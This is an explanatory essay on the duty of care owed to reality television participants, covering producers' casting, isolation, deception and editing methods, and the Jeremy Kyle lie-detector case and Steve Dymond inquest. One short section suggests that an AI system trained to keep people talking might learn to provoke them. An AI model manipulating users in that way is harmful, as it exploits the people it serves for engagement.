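# The Duty of Care Owed to People Placed in Engineered Stressful Situations, from Reality Television to AI

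## What is a duty of care when the stress is planned?

In the reality television programme *Married at First Sight*, a panel of experts pairs strangers, who marry or go through a mock wedding on the day they meet. The idea came from Denmark, according to the Royal Television Society's *Married at First Sight* (2021), and Britain and Australia have their own versions. After the British wedding, the couple go on honeymoon, move into an apartment together and share a bed. Emily Coleman, who researches the experiences of people in documentary television, argues in The Conversation's *Married at First Sight* (2026) that the show's design includes an expectation of physical and emotional intimacy, which words such as "husband", "wife" and "vows" strengthen. New Statesman's *Married at First Sight relies on cruelty* (2026) contrasts the show with an ordinary first date, where a person who has doubts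 can go home.

The couples have no scripted lines and act for themselves in a situation that other people have designed. This is known as constructed reality. The participants are members of the public, whom British regulators call "contributors". The producer is whoever designs and runs the situation, meaning the production company and, where it shares control, the broadcaster. A format is the reusable design of a programme: its rules, setting, rewards and sequence of events. Constructed programmes can be gentle. The British broadcaster Channel 4 included the baking contest *Bake Off* among its constructed shows when it wrote to the regulator in 2019.

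A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to protect someone from foreseeable harm. It is awkward to apply to a programme like *Married at First Sight*, because the producers want some of the strain that a careful person would normally try to prevent.

### What the producer controls

Producers of constructed reality decide who takes part, what participants know, what the rules reward, and how participants can leave. In ordinary life, people mostly settle these things for themselves or leave them to chance. *The Dark Side of Reality TV* (2016) gives a good inside view of all four decisions. Jelle Mast, a media researcher in Brussels, interviewed 14 programme makers and 34 participants from Flemish programmes, among them local versions of *Temptation Island* and a *Survivor*-style contest called *Expedition Robinson*. He also read several standard contracts.

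Casting is the form of control that viewers know best, but producers can choose only from the people who come forward. The producer of a parenting-advice programme told Mast that he had tried to recruit a wider range of families but failed because middle-class parents guarded their privacy more closely.

Programme makers have more freedom in deciding what to tell participants. An editor told Mast that you can warn people that strangers will recognise them and perhaps laugh at them, but that you would rather not say it too loudly, since "it's just that unknowing attitude you want". The contracts added to participants' uncertainty by outlining the format and then letting the broadcaster change the rules on its own, "within acceptable limits". Even a participant who had read every page could not be sure what would happen.

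The reward rule shapes how people treat one another. When contestants vote each other out, they have reason to form alliances, and the loser is left thinking, as one creative director put it, "Of all the people who are left, I'm the least liked." Another producer told Mast that his team was proudest of having avoided this, because players on his show went out on skill and nobody became a scapegoat. Both programmes eliminated contestants, but voting them out caused more strain than eliminating them on skill.

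The contracts that Mast read barred participants from withdrawing at any point, under threat of a fine, and required them to keep inside information about the show confidential for ten years. A participant in *Ticket to the Tribes*, which sent Western families to live with remote communities, recalled moments when she could no longer stand the cameras and remembered that she had signed. These were a handful of Flemish contracts from before 2016, and terms elsewhere may be milder, but Mast found them similar to the American contracts that other researchers had described.

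Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, treats producers' control as a risk in itself. Its *Guidance notes on Section Seven* (2021) include a sample risk matrix for programme makers. On control, an observational documentary about a real situation is low risk, directed scenes are medium risk, and an artificial environment where producers have "near total control" of the setting and of what people do in it is high risk. Other rows cover distance from home, contact with friends and family, shared accommodation that may disturb sleep, and devices such as lie detectors. The matrix has no row for the terms on which a participant can quit, which is an odd omission because being able to leave limits the harm from the other risks.

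### Three senses of the duty

People use "duty of care" for three different obligations, moral, regulatory and legal, and much confusion about reality television comes from mixing them up. Programme makers do distinguish between them. In its *Production Guide Menu*, Discovery instructs the companies that make its programmes to plan for "ethical regulatory and legal measures" as separate matters.

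A producer owes participants a moral duty simply because of the power it has over them. Mast argues that this duty is more immediate than any owed to the audience, because producers control both what happens to participants and how they appear afterwards. He says it includes informing and preparing candidates as well as possible, and never treating them merely as a means to a successful programme. In RTS's *Ofcom's new duty of care guidelines to protect TV talent*, Damian Collins, the MP who chaired a parliamentary inquiry into reality television, saw nothing special in the duty, which he said put members of the public on a par with the professionals around them. No tribunal enforces a moral duty, so a producer that neglects it risks only a bad conscience and a damaged reputation.

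In Britain, the regulatory duty is set out in the Broadcasting Code, which since April 2021 has told broadcasters to take "due care" of anyone who might be at risk of significant harm from being featured in a programme. Ofcom explained in its final decision on the change, *Protecting participants in TV and radio programmes* (2020), that "due" means proportionate to the risk. A caller to a radio phone-in may need no special care, while someone who spends weeks in a sealed house under constant filming may need a great deal. Coleman writes that producers are now "legally required" to take due care, which is a little too strong. The provision is one of the Code's "Practices", which are addressed to broadcasters, and a broadcaster who ignores a Practice breaches the Code only if this results in unfairness to someone in the programme, as Nicolotti Squires (2026), Ofcom's director for broadcasting,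 explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee.

The legal duty is the one a court will enforce, usually by ordering compensation. To win a negligence claim, an injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. Whether a producer owes a participant such a duty depends on the country and on how the court sees their relationship. An employer plainly owes one to its staff. A personal-injury lawyer writing for the Australian Lawyers Alliance in 2026 asked whether *Married at First Sight* participants might count as employees. The lawyer thought the participants' schedule made the idea less implausible than it first seemed.

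A producer can satisfy one of these duties and fail another. Suppose a production company films a woman through a humiliating week, she falls ill, and the editors then cut her from the series. Ofcom, which regulates after broadcast, stated in 2020 that its fairness provisions do not apply to material that never airs. ITV, a British broadcaster, had asked it to make clear that the new Practice would not cover people who are filmed and then left out. So the broadcaster has broken no fairness rule. But cutting her did not change what the company owed her morally, and a court could still hear her claim, because negligence depends on the injury, whether or not the footage airs.

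The broadcaster Channel 4 noted the same gap in 2019, saying that a participant may suffer great harm even when nothing offensive is broadcast, and that viewers may be outraged on behalf of someone who is perfectly content. It also described its care for contributors as "separate to and including" its responsibilities under the Code.

Producers try to meet all three duties with a single welfare protocol, a production's written procedures for screening, supporting and protecting participants. Aftercare is the part that applies after filming and broadcast. CPL, the company that made the British *Married at First Sight*, screened candidates psychologically, employed dedicated welfare teams and offered psychological support afterwards. Coleman doubts that such measures protect people as well as they seem to. She argues that they may reassure participants who would otherwise be cautious, and so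 help risky formats survive. Her interviewees, who came from other factual programmes, typically found the care bureaucratic, and one called her sessions with the psychologist "box-ticking". The interviews are good evidence of how the care felt, but they cannot establish whether it helps risky formats survive, which is Coleman's inference.

### Planned and accidental stress

Duties of care usually deal with harm that is a by-product of some other activity. Delivering goods for a haulage firm can exhaust the driver, but if the firm prevents the exhaustion, the goods still arrive. Similarly, if someone falls ill while a documentary crew is filming their family, the crew did not arrange the illness and would have had a film without it.

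Suppose a producer plans a stressful dinner by seating two quarrelling couples at the same table. She expects a row, and the programme is worth more if it happens. Her foresight, her choice of seating and her potential profit each change the duty of care she owes the couples.

Foresight matters because every sense of the duty concerns harm that a reasonable person could see coming. One clause in the contracts Mast studied required the contestant to answer any question about the programme "whatever his/her state of mind at the moment of questioning", which strongly suggests that its drafters expected contestants to become upset. Such awareness may also matter in court. *From Confessional to Comment Section*, an article in the University of Miami's law review, notes that courts in other fields have treated a defendant's knowledge of a danger as relevant to whether a duty exists, when the defendant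 carried on without meaningful safeguards.

It matters that producers choose the stress, because they could have made a milder programme. Coleman reports claims by production insiders that early series of the British *Married at First Sight* were more observational, and that the makers later copied the Australian version, with its group dinner parties and confrontations. An opinion piece, Women's Agenda's *MAFS UK*, describes volatile relationships in the Australian programme as "core ingredients" rather than side effects. But some shows depend on distress more than others. One producer told Mast that on a different sort of show the reaction to someone struggling would be "This is interesting, she's breaking down", but that her own programme had enough other layers that the team fetched the psychologist.

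The producer's interest in profit is at odds with the participant's interests. The haulage firm can eliminate the exhaustion and still provide its service, but a format built on conflict may have little left without it. Channel 4 ended the British *Married at First Sight* in November 2026, after three women had alleged rape or sexual assault by their on-screen husbands, which the men deny. At the time, the broadcaster called its reviewers' welfare recommendations feasible but said that adopting all of them would fundamentally alter the format. Its chief executive also thought the programme had run its course, so welfare may not have been the deciding reason.

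Unlike an accident, planned stress gives a producer time to protect participants. A producer who knows which evening will be hard can screen for people who would take it badly, have a psychologist in the building, and stop if necessary. Ofcom's *Protecting participants in TV and radio programmes* (2019), which first proposed the new rules, used similar reasoning. It said the steps Ofcom expected would depend partly on how much control the programme maker had over a person's experience. A producer with more control has more responsibility for participants and is better able to help them.

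Planned and accidental stress are harder to tell apart after broadcast. Producers don't plan the abuse that strangers send to participants online, but some programmes now carry notices asking viewers to be civil, which the Miami article takes as a sign that producers expect harassment. The producer foresees this stress, and perhaps benefits from the attention it brings, without having chosen it.

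### Why adults might want it anyway

Planned stress is not wrong in itself. People enter ultramarathons and pay to be frightened, and many are glad afterwards. Ofcom's 2019 proposals began from the principle that people should be able to express themselves by taking part in programmes if they want to, and its 2020 decision accepted that many will still want to when they know it could harm them. But Channel 4 objected that the 2019 draft presumed every participant to be vulnerable. It worried that nervous broadcasters would stop casting anyone who might need looking after, and that only a narrow section of society would then appear on television. Taking part can also have ordinary attractions, and the Royal Television Society's article on *Married at First Sight* acknowledges that, despite the drama, the programme gives people a chance of love and friendship.

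It is harder to decide how much weight to give a participant's own verdict. One contestant on *Expedition Robinson* told Mast about a challenge in which the players sat in cages and tried to outlast one another. Her husband thought it cruel, something you would not do to an animal. She and the others did not see it that way because they wanted to stay in the game, but she added that you become so absorbed that "you actually don't pause for a moment". Another contestant on the same programme said that it had left him feeling worthless, treated "like a dog". The first contestant's account is a reason to respect the players' choice, but it also raises doubt about how much they were still choosing once the game had begun.

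People's freedom to take part in such programmes is a strong argument against banning them, but it is much less useful for deciding how producers should treat participants. A climber who hires a guide accepts the cold and the height but still expects the guide to check the ropes.

### Why the question now reaches AI

Software can have the same four controls. Situation-arranging AI is an AI system that chooses whom people interact with, under what rules, with what information or with what provocation. A matchmaking system can pick the partner, decide how much each person sees of the other, favour those who reply quickly, and make the service easy or hard to quit. Other systems host group conversations, play a furious customer so that a trainee can practise, or keep up a romance with the user. Ofcom asks whether the production team creates or largely controls the participant's environment.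 One could ask the same question of the developer that built the AI system and the deployer that offers it to the public. It is harder to say whether the stress is planned with AI. A television producer knows who chose the seating at dinner, whereas a system trained to keep people talking might learn to provoke them without any employee having chosen that. Ofcom's fairness rules apply only to what a broadcaster has aired, and these systems usually involve no broadcast.

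## How do producers create conflict and emotion?

Producers of constructed reality create conflict and emotion mostly by controlling the situation and, later, the footage, so they rarely have to tell anyone to shout or cry. The shouting is usually the participant's own act, which lets a producer truthfully call the programme unscripted.

### Evidence from the people involved

Filming happens out of public view, so most evidence about these methods comes from interviews with people who made the programmes or appeared in them. Mast's Flemish study is unusually useful because its 48 interviews cover both groups. The professionals worked mostly on the creative side, and seven participants had a privileged role, such as the "tempters" on *Temptation Island* or the secret saboteur in the game *The Mole*. Mast coded the transcripts by theme, focused on recurring themes, and read the transcripts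 alongside the contracts. He sorted the problems he found into four types of harm.

Intrusion is a loss of control over who has access to a person's private life, which for Mast includes feelings as well as private spaces such as the bedroom. Humiliation is treatment that lowers a person's dignity. Mast separates the act from the feeling, so a producer may have humiliated a contestant even if she laughs it off. Misrepresentation covers giving viewers a false picture of participants and giving participants a false picture of the programme. Appropriation is the commercial use of someone's name or image. It mostly concerns property, but it is more serious for participants than for actors because participants appear as themselves.

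Interviews can show that a practice exists and are the best way to learn how it feels, but they cannot show how common it is. For *Televisual transformations*, Boross (2024) contacted 252 crew members from Britain, North America and the Netherlands, and 15 (about 6%) agreed to talk. Those who did may have been unusually proud of their work or unusually uneasy about it. One cameraman said he had replied because somebody needed to get to the bottom of it. Many of the 15 had worked on programmes that set out to help people, such as *Hoarders*, where practices may differ from those on a dating show. Participants are limited in a different way, since they know what happened to them but often have to guess why.

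### Casting

"We want people to get into conflicts," a casting director told Boross. A casting assistant thought conflict would happen on its own if you put enough personalities in a room. Neither of them has to plan a particular quarrel. At home, people keep the peace partly by avoiding those they can't stand, and casting removes that option. A participant can still be polite, but she has to do it every day with someone the producers may have chosen because the two of them would clash.

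Producers of programmes that promise to change people's lives look for need as well as temperament. The same casting assistant said that nobody wants to watch a slightly overweight person lose a little weight. He also wanted energetic people who would talk, since "We are not here just as a clinic". The ideal applicant is therefore both entertaining and in serious trouble, and may find it especially hard to turn down help, whatever comes with it. Candidates do undergo psychological screening, but Boross's interviewees commonly described its main purpose as checking that people could cope with online comments. He notes that they did not mention the emotional strain of filming.

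Direct evidence that producers seek out vulnerable people for drama is harder to find. In *A Study into Reality Television Production in New Zealand*, O'Connor (2025) recalls working on *Surprise Wedding*, a 2004 Australian programme in which women proposed to their boyfriends. She writes that every couple had been through something fairly traumatic, and that some were still going through it. She does not say that the producers chose them for this reason, but it is hard to believe that it was chance.

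Producers can change contestants' appearance and belongings to fit a role after they arrive. O'Connor cites an anonymous contestant on another Australian show, who told *The Guardian* that the production had dressed her in clothes she would not normally wear, given one contestant glasses with the wrong prescription, and swapped another's guitar for a ukulele.

### Isolation from family, phones and clocks

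*Focusing on Reality TV* (Patterson, 2013) gives the best account of isolation, based on interviews with 14 women from talent contests, most of them Canadian programmes such as *Canada's Next Top Model* and *Project Runway Canada*. Many said that when they arrived, staff put them in a hotel room, told them to stay there, searched their luggage, and took away their phones and identity documents. One designer watched staff count her money to the last penny and seal it in a bag. "You're nobody at that point," she said. Without money or papers, she could not have taken a taxi home.

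Contact with home was limited and awkward. One woman had a single five-minute call while on the show. The production recorded it and barred her from discussing the contest, so she and her family talked about whether she was eating. Another called her flatmate, got the answering machine, and began leaving a message in French, but the director told her she wasn't allowed to speak French.

Several women also lost track of time. The designer said that the crew lit the workrooms like daylight, and that people who stepped outside for a cigarette would find it was ten at night. On a different programme, a group of singers up late on a balcony didn't know the time until one of them shouted the question into an empty courtyard and a voice answered that it was 3:20.

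Producers have a legitimate reason to limit contestants' contact with their families, because a contest filmed months before broadcast is worth little if the result leaks. Contestants on *Canadian Idol*, which aired live, did not face the same limits. Secrecy doesn't explain the lighting, but the crew needed light to film, so it may not have been meant to disorient anyone. The designer believed it was, and called the producers "trained in psychological warfare".

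Isolation changes what a participant wants, whatever the producers' motive for it. One of the singers had entered for the television exposure and hardly cared about winning. By the end, she told Patterson, winning was all she cared about, because "there's nothing else in your life". She also couldn't ring a friend who might have reminded her that it was only a television programme.

Crews can deepen participants' isolation by not talking to them. "We should be ghosts," a camera operator told Boross. He said participants try to chat with the crew in the first week, but if the crew ignore them, they give up during the second week and turn to one another, which is what the production wants.

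### Withheld and false information

Mast distinguishes between misinforming people by accident and disinforming them on purpose. Accidents happen because television professionals forget how odd their routines look to an outsider. Viewers see only the finished episode, yet one reporter assured Mast that people nowadays know how a programme works because they watch such things every day. One of Patterson's contestants prepared by watching American episodes of her show, but many of the women were still unprepared for what happened at the hotel.

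Some formats are built around deliberate deception. On *FBoy Island*, three women choose among a group of men, half of whom have come for a cash prize and half, supposedly, for love. The women know that some of the men are lying and have agreed to a game of working out which ones. *Surprise Wedding* was much less fair. According to O'Connor, the producers told the men that their girlfriends were taking part in a makeover programme. This explained the women's absence and the crew's questions about the relationship, so the men had no reason to be guarded in their answers. By the time a man learned what the programme was, he could only say yes or no in front of his friends and family.

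A producer can also lie to one person within an otherwise open format. O'Connor reports that Sarah Gertrude Shapiro, who worked on the American version of *The Bachelor*, in which many women compete for one man, admitted telling contestants that he was going to choose them and propose. O'Connor suggests that without the false hope this gave them, an elimination would have had little drama. A contestant who believed the lie might well stay and open up when she would otherwise have protected herself. This is one former producer's account of one programme, and she later made a satirical drama series out of the experience. However, she was admitting to conduct that reflects badly on her, which is some reason to believe her.

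Smaller deceptions are probably more routine. A Dutch programme's director told Boross that she presents the day to participants as something they will do together, although the team has already planned all of it. Other crew members said that people commit more fully when they feel the ideas are their own. Participants might have done the same things if asked directly, but they would have known they could refuse.

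### Rules and rewards

Producers can set contestants against each other by holding elimination votes or making something scarce. On *The Bachelor*, women compete for the man's time at a party, where he takes them aside one at a time while the rest wait and watch. A woman who minds can say so and look jealous on camera, or keep quiet and lose her turn. *FBoy Island* gives some of the men a financial reason to feign affection. *Heartbreak Island*, a New Zealand dating show described by O'Connor, ranked its contestants purely on their looks.

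Rules may also give some participants power over others. *That'll Teach 'Em* put teenagers in a re-created old-fashioned school, with adults playing strict teachers. One of the adults told Mast that some decisions had gone too far for him, and that pupils were sometimes humiliated in ways the broadcast did not show. He said he would happily have played a brutal teacher in a film, because everyone would have known it was fiction.

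Screen time is also a reward, and it can produce conflict without any written rule. In *Producers and Participants in Reality TV Production*, Arcy describes how cast members of *The Real Housewives*, an American series about wealthy women, tried to advertise their own products on the show. Editors cut those scenes in early seasons, but when the women began having emotional outbursts at their product events, the editors kept the scenes in. The women got publicity for their products but gave up much of their control over how they were portrayed.

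People in talent contests noticed the same incentive. A designer told Patterson that the judges kept saving a weak competitor who cried and screamed, and she guessed that they were doing it for the drama. Whether or not she was right, a contestant who believes that drama keeps people in has a reason to create it. Another woman was puzzled that her rivals were so unfriendly, since contestants had no vote and being nasty could not help anyone win. She attributed it to the wish for drama that would make people watch.

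When rules and personalities don't produce enough conflict or emotion, the crew may step in. One director told Boross that he began a pilot intending to let things happen, but within a week the team had decided it needed "triggers" and was inventing the episodes itself.

### Interviews that stir things up

Participants in most of these programmes are regularly interviewed alone, by a producer or in front of a camera, about the others. These interviews supply the commentary that viewers hear over a scene, and they also let the producer talk privately with each participant. A producer who has just heard one woman complain about another can ask the second what she thinks of the complaint. The question can be truthful and still give the two women something to fight about. The second woman can decide how to respond, but she didn't ask to hear about the complaint and doesn't know what the producer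 has left out.

Mast uses the term "divide and record" for programme makers purposely intervening to induce negative emotions, either openly through games and evictions or covertly through interviews and video diaries. He gives no example at that point, and there is less evidence for this technique than for isolation or editing. But the contract clause requiring contestants to answer questions in any state of mind left them little room to avoid such interviews.

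Producers may also prompt a feeling in contestants by displaying it themselves. According to O'Connor, Shapiro carried lemons and jalapeños in her pockets so that she could make her own eyes water and get contestants to cry too. People tend to cry with someone who is crying, and contestants who did so were responding to sympathy she had faked.

### Trust

These techniques work poorly on someone who distrusts the crew. A director told Boross that she even thinks about touching people at the right moment, because her job is to persuade them to say and do things. She also said they had to be able to trust her, and she seems to have meant both statements. Arcy quotes Andy Cohen, an executive producer of *The Real Housewives*, describing himself as the cast's "shrink", "cheerleader" and referee.

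Such a relationship makes it harder to refuse a question than it would be with a stranger, because declining to confide in the one person who has been kind to you all week feels like an insult. If the production has also taken your phone, you may have nobody else to confide in. Some of the kindness is no doubt real, and a producer who likes a participant may protect her. But unlike a therapist or a friend, the producer has an episode to deliver. A BBC producer told Boross that crews open people up, take what they want and leave, "and suddenly they are on their own again".

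The need to keep participants' trust sets some limits on producers. A cameraman observed that participants stop responding and opening up when producers push them in the worst way, so even a cynical producer has a reason to treat them decently, but only as long as the production needs them.

### Editing and the frankenbite

Editing can change what a participant appears to have done. Editors have a great deal of freedom because they have so much footage to choose from. By Cohen's figures, a 45-minute episode of *The Real Housewives* comes from more than 85 hours of footage, so over 99% of it is cut. One of O'Connor's interviewees said that an elimination ceremony could take four hours to film, on as many as seven cameras, for about ten minutes of television.

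A frankenbite is a statement that an editor assembles from separate pieces of recorded speech. Becker (2017), in *The Frankenbite*, explains that editors use the word for several kinds of edits. Some tidy the speech, for example by removing "um" or replacing a word that the microphone missed. Others use stray lines to narrate an event that no camera caught. The most extreme join words from unrelated sentences into a new one with a meaning the speaker never intended.

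Becker, himself a documentary editor, interviewed 50 editors in Canada and the United States. Twenty-two worked only on reality television, eight only on documentaries and 20 on both. Forty-one of the 50, including some documentary editors, used frankenbites, but only a few said they had used them to create a new meaning. One made a woman who had denied having sex with someone appear to say that she had. The producers wanted the clip for a demonstration reel to sell a series, and the editor said he would have refused to make it for broadcast. When another participant would not repeat an anti-gay remark on camera, the editor pieced it together, but the producer removed it for fear of a backlash.

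Becker found his editors through professional bodies and personal contacts, so 41 out of 50 is not an estimate for the whole industry, but it is strong evidence that the basic technique is ordinary. The few who admitted inventing meanings are probably an undercount, since editors have good reason to keep quiet about it. Some editors also thought outright invention was bad craft, because a false story is hard to sustain over a whole programme.

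An editor can mislead viewers without changing anybody's words. In the 1990s Becker edited a documentary in which a former South African soldier says that he has changed. As he says it, he glances up because a doorbell has rung. Becker removed the sound, and viewers took the glance as a sign of guilt. In another case, a man "freaks out" three times in an hour of film, and an editor put the three outbursts together in 30 seconds. The man had done everything that viewers saw, but the editing made him seem constantly on edge.

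Editors may settle on a character first and then choose footage to fit. One told O'Connor that once the team has decided a woman is nerdy and awkward, "You get rid of the stuff that doesn't tell that story". O'Connor also showed her interviewees a scene from the New Zealand *Bachelor* in which a contestant tries out her French on a date. Judging from the finished scene and their professional experience of making similar ones, they thought the production had added pauses and awkward looks to make her seem foolish. Editors also distort events to create suspense. One had worked on a dating show where two people clearly liked each other from the start, and the edit had to play this down because otherwise there would have been no contest.

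Some productions organise the work so that sympathy for participants does not affect editing decisions. A producer told Boross that he keeps directors, and anyone else who has worked closely with participants, out of the edit. He said that someone who has never met a participant has "a little more freedom to play with their words".

### How participants push back

Participants can resist some of this. The women Patterson interviewed soon worked out what made footage unusable. Some swore at the camera or stared straight into it when they wanted to keep a moment private. One would apologise to the cameraman afterwards, explaining that she was swearing at the camera and not at him. Others unplugged their microphones in the toilet, until someone came to the door and told them to plug back in. A group of designers found a clock radio under a bed and listened to it in secret.

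The bathroom became the main refuge because on some shows the crew could not film a woman who was alone in there. One contestant would say she needed the toilet, lock the door and read on the floor for ten minutes. On the singers' programme, people also had private conversations there, and so much happened behind the locked door that the production removed the locks. One of the singers later tried to get out for an evening. She hid her hair under a scarf and got into a guest's car, but a member of staff recognised her at once. She then ran downhill through the scrub until she reached a fence with a drop of about ten feet on the far side.

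Patterson wants to avoid describing women on these shows as either victims or empowered. She concludes that their resistance disrupts production without stopping it, which seems right. They gained a few minutes of privacy, and probably some self-respect, but none of the women in Patterson's account got a rule changed in their favour. Not all of them wanted to resist. One woman named her microphone pack Fernando, did as the crew asked, and was irritated by people who argued and kept everybody waiting.

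Pushing back is no easier for participants after broadcast. According to Arcy, Bethenny Frankel, one of the "housewives", wrote on her blog that an argument about a party invitation felt manufactured. A blog post could not reach nearly as many people as the series had.

### How producers defend their methods

The producers in these studies generally do not deny what they do. One told Mast that anyone who saw the raw footage would agree that the broadcast treated people with respect. A BBC producer told Boross that editors mostly make people look nicer, because viewers won't follow someone they dislike. Ten of Becker's editors also said that their cutting made participants look or sound better. This is believable, since unedited speech is often clumsy, but it is hard to check because the production keeps the footage. It also does not address the treatment of participants who are presented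 as villains for the sake of the story.

Other producers argue that the experience does people good. A director told Boross that most participants are not used to being seen and that cameras make them feel stronger. Another producer said that ordinary lives are a jumble of circumstances and that television gives them a story. Boross's earlier finding that participants were generally satisfied with the finished programme gives this argument some support. But several of his interviewees expressed doubts once they stopped giving the official version. A cameraman who had worked on *Hoarders*, which clears the homes of people who cannot throw things away, called it "a freak show" and wondered if some participants ended up more damaged.

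In *Is manipulation within the construct of reality television ethical?*, Whitlock (2012) questioned scholars and psychologists in the United States, Australia and Britain about this. She concluded that almost everyone involved in reality television manipulates someone else. She found some of this manipulation necessary, and some even ethical by Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means. Some was blatantly unethical by the same principle, because people were using others purely for their own ends. She also found that important production processes were not standardised, which left room for deception. Her conclusion that almost everyone manipulates fits the "housewives" who staged outbursts to sell their products. But producers have more power to manipulate than contestants, who can spoil a shot but can't take the lock off the door as the production can.

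An executive producer on *Hoarders* offered the defence that shifts the most responsibility onto participants. She told Boross that her own production had tight protocols, but that networks differ, so people need to do their research and choose carefully where they appear. Boross sees a paradox in this, because producers of such programmes recruit people on the grounds that they cannot manage their own lives, then rely on them to choose the right programme.

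## What harm have participants suffered, and did the programmes cause it?

Participants in reality programmes have suffered distress, humiliation and harassment from strangers, and some have later died by suicide. It is very hard to show that a programme contributed to a death, though fairly easy to show that it upset someone. The more common harms also matter, even though the deaths get most of the attention. In *The Psychological Risks in Reality TV and How Aftercare Should be Done*, Oates (2019), a psychologist, recalls advising on the risks to child performers, which included distress, lowered self-esteem, loss of dignity, anxiety and bullying. He argues that adults face the same risks.

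Harm may come from the situation that producers arrange, from the way they edit the footage, or from the audience's response. These causes often combine, but a safeguard against one may not work against another. For example, a psychologist on set can help a participant who becomes distressed during filming, but can do little about hostile messages from viewers two years later.

### The lie detector on *The Jeremy Kyle Show*

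*The Jeremy Kyle Show* was a British daytime programme on which guests argued about family and relationship problems in front of a studio audience. ITV, which made and broadcast it, considered it a talk show rather than reality television, but as in reality television, its producers arranged confrontations between members of the public. Many guests came for a lie-detector test, often to convince a partner that they had been faithful. The test records heart rate, sweating and other bodily changes, which an examiner uses to judge whether the person is lying. Jeremy Kyle, the presenter, then announced the result on stage.

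ITV executives defended the test before MPs in June 2019 (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2019). Tom McLennan, an executive producer, said repeatedly that staff told every guest the test was not 100% accurate. Neither he nor Graham Stanier, the director of aftercare, could say how accurate it was. Stanier preferred to warn guests that some people fail while telling the truth. Carolyn McCall, ITV's chief executive, said estimates ranged from 60% to 95%.

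If the test is equally accurate for honest and dishonest people, then out of 1,000 honest guests, 50 would fail at 95% accuracy and 400 would fail at 60%. Even without the true figure, the producers could have known that, over enough episodes, Kyle would publicly tell honest people that they had failed.

Stanier agreed that guests who disputed a result became distressed, which comes close to admitting that the situation caused harm. His team told guests they could walk off the stage if they felt uncomfortable, but the cameras followed those who did. He had never stopped a recording because Kyle was confronting someone, or suggested that a distraught guest retake the test. McLennan rejected the word "exploit" and said guests were regular viewers who knew what to expect.

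The committee later watched behind-the-scenes footage from a whistleblower. The Independent reported that its chair, Damian Collins, said there was "no safe space" for a highly distressed guest once the cameras were rolling. According to The Journal, the MPs were particularly worried about the treatment of a young man who could be heard punching a wall.

Editing probably did less damage here than on the dating shows and talent contests. McLennan said the team recorded at most 55 minutes for a 50-minute episode. The MPs pointed out that editors could cut Kyle's abusive language, which would make the encounter look milder than it had been for the guest. Some harm did follow broadcast. City A.M.'s *ITV used Facebook to find Jeremy Kyle Show contestants* quotes a former guest who told the committee that his "whole life fell into oblivion" after his episode aired.

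ITV could point to a substantial welfare operation. It turned away 90% of applicants, employed a psychotherapist and three mental health nurses, telephoned guests within 24 hours and paid for counselling. That year it also put 13 people through residential rehabilitation. Its other evidence was weaker. The production team itself estimated that 75% of episodes included a positive resolution. ITV also told the committee that only seven of about 20,000 guests had ever complained to Ofcom, which upheld none of the complaints, but a person in crisis may not know that Ofcom exists.

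### What the coroner found about Steve Dymond

Steve Dymond, who was 63, went on the show in May 2019 to prove to his fiancée that he had not cheated on her. He had phoned 40 to 50 times to ask for a place. *Jeremy Kyle 'exonerated' as coroner clears show of blame over man's death* (Mitchell, 2024) describes how he got through the screening. Doctors had diagnosed him with a depressive disorder in 1995, and he had harmed himself several times between then and 2005. The programme turned him down at first because of his depression and the medication a doctor had prescribed for it. Dymond then got his GP to write that his mood was better and that he had never taken the medication, and one of the show's nurses assessed him as suitable. Not taking prescribed medication does not obviously make a patient safer, although the nurse did make her own assessment.

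Dymond failed the test. *HM Coroner concludes that Stephen Dymond took his own life after appearing* (2024), by his family's solicitors, Bindmans, describes the recording. It quotes Kyle as saying that "we stand 100%" by the test, which undercut the warning that ITV's witnesses later relied on. Kyle also told Dymond, "I wouldn't trust you with a chocolate button". At the inquest, Kyle said that he had tried to "de-escalate" the situation and that he was not responsible for selecting guests or caring for them afterwards.

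After the recording, Dymond told a researcher that he wished he were dead. Within half an hour the aftercare team considered him "emotionally contained" and cleared him to go home, with a plan for follow-up therapy. His landlady told the inquest that he talked of suicide on the way back, and she called the show a "tipping point". He died within about a week. ITV cancelled the programme and never broadcast the episode, so neither the edit nor abuse from viewers can have contributed to his death. Any effect the show had came from the situation itself, including the studio audience booing him, or perhaps from dread of the broadcast.

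The coroner, Jason Pegg, concluded in September 2024 that Dymond died by suicide. He said that Dymond's distress was "probably exacerbated" by his belief that an important relationship had ended, after the programme suggested that he had lied to his partner. Pegg thought it possible, but "not probable", that the manner of Dymond's experience on the show had added to this distress. He found no reliable evidence that the appearance had probably caused or contributed to the death, so he did not record it as a contributing factor.

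ITV News' *Coroner finds 'no causal link' between guest's appearance on The Jeremy Kyle* (2024) quotes Pegg's reasons, which included the other pressures in Dymond's life, his history of mental illness, and the lack of independent expert evidence to support what he had told family and friends. Pegg also noted that Dymond had watched the show and knew Kyle's style, that he had not complained to the aftercare team, and that the notes he left did not criticise the programme. The solicitors say that a message to his partner did blame it. On the lie-detector result, Pegg found insufficient evidence that Dymond had lied.

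A statement for Kyle said that the coroner, Pegg, had "clearly and unequivocally" found that Kyle did not contribute to Dymond's death in any way. That goes further than the findings. Pegg decided that the evidence did not show that the programme probably contributed, which is different from deciding that it made no difference. St John's Chambers' *A review on causation* (2024), written by two barristers, explains that a coroner in an ordinary inquest can treat something as a cause only if it probably made a more than trivial contribution. A wider kind of inquest, held where a public authority may have breached the right to life, also allows the coroner to record possible causes. According to the review, Pegg could then have recorded the possibility that the show added to Dymond's distress.

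Coroners sometimes find that an outside decision led to a suicide. Jodey Whiting died two weeks after the British government stopped her sickness benefit, and Leigh Day's *Coroner finds stopping benefits triggered the death of Jodey Whiting following second* (2025) reports that her second inquest found that this decision triggered her death. Her case shows that the test can be met, although Dymond's family did not meet it. Still, Dymond came to believe that his relationship was over after hearing a result that the producers had arranged to announce, so it is hard to separate the programme from his distress as completely as Kyle's statement does. The records of his calm afterwards also came from the show's own staff.

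ITV emphasised another of Pegg's findings, that the programme had comprehensive welfare procedures and followed them with Dymond. This finding clears the staff of ignoring the procedures, but it does not show that the procedures were good enough.

### *Love Island*

On ITV's *Love Island*, young people live in a villa in Mallorca for up to eight weeks and form couples, and viewers vote for the winners. Sophie Gradon, a 2016 contestant, died by suicide in 2018, and Mike Thalassitis, a 2017 contestant, died by suicide in 2019. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Reality tv inquiry* page gives their deaths and Dymond's as the reason for the investigation.

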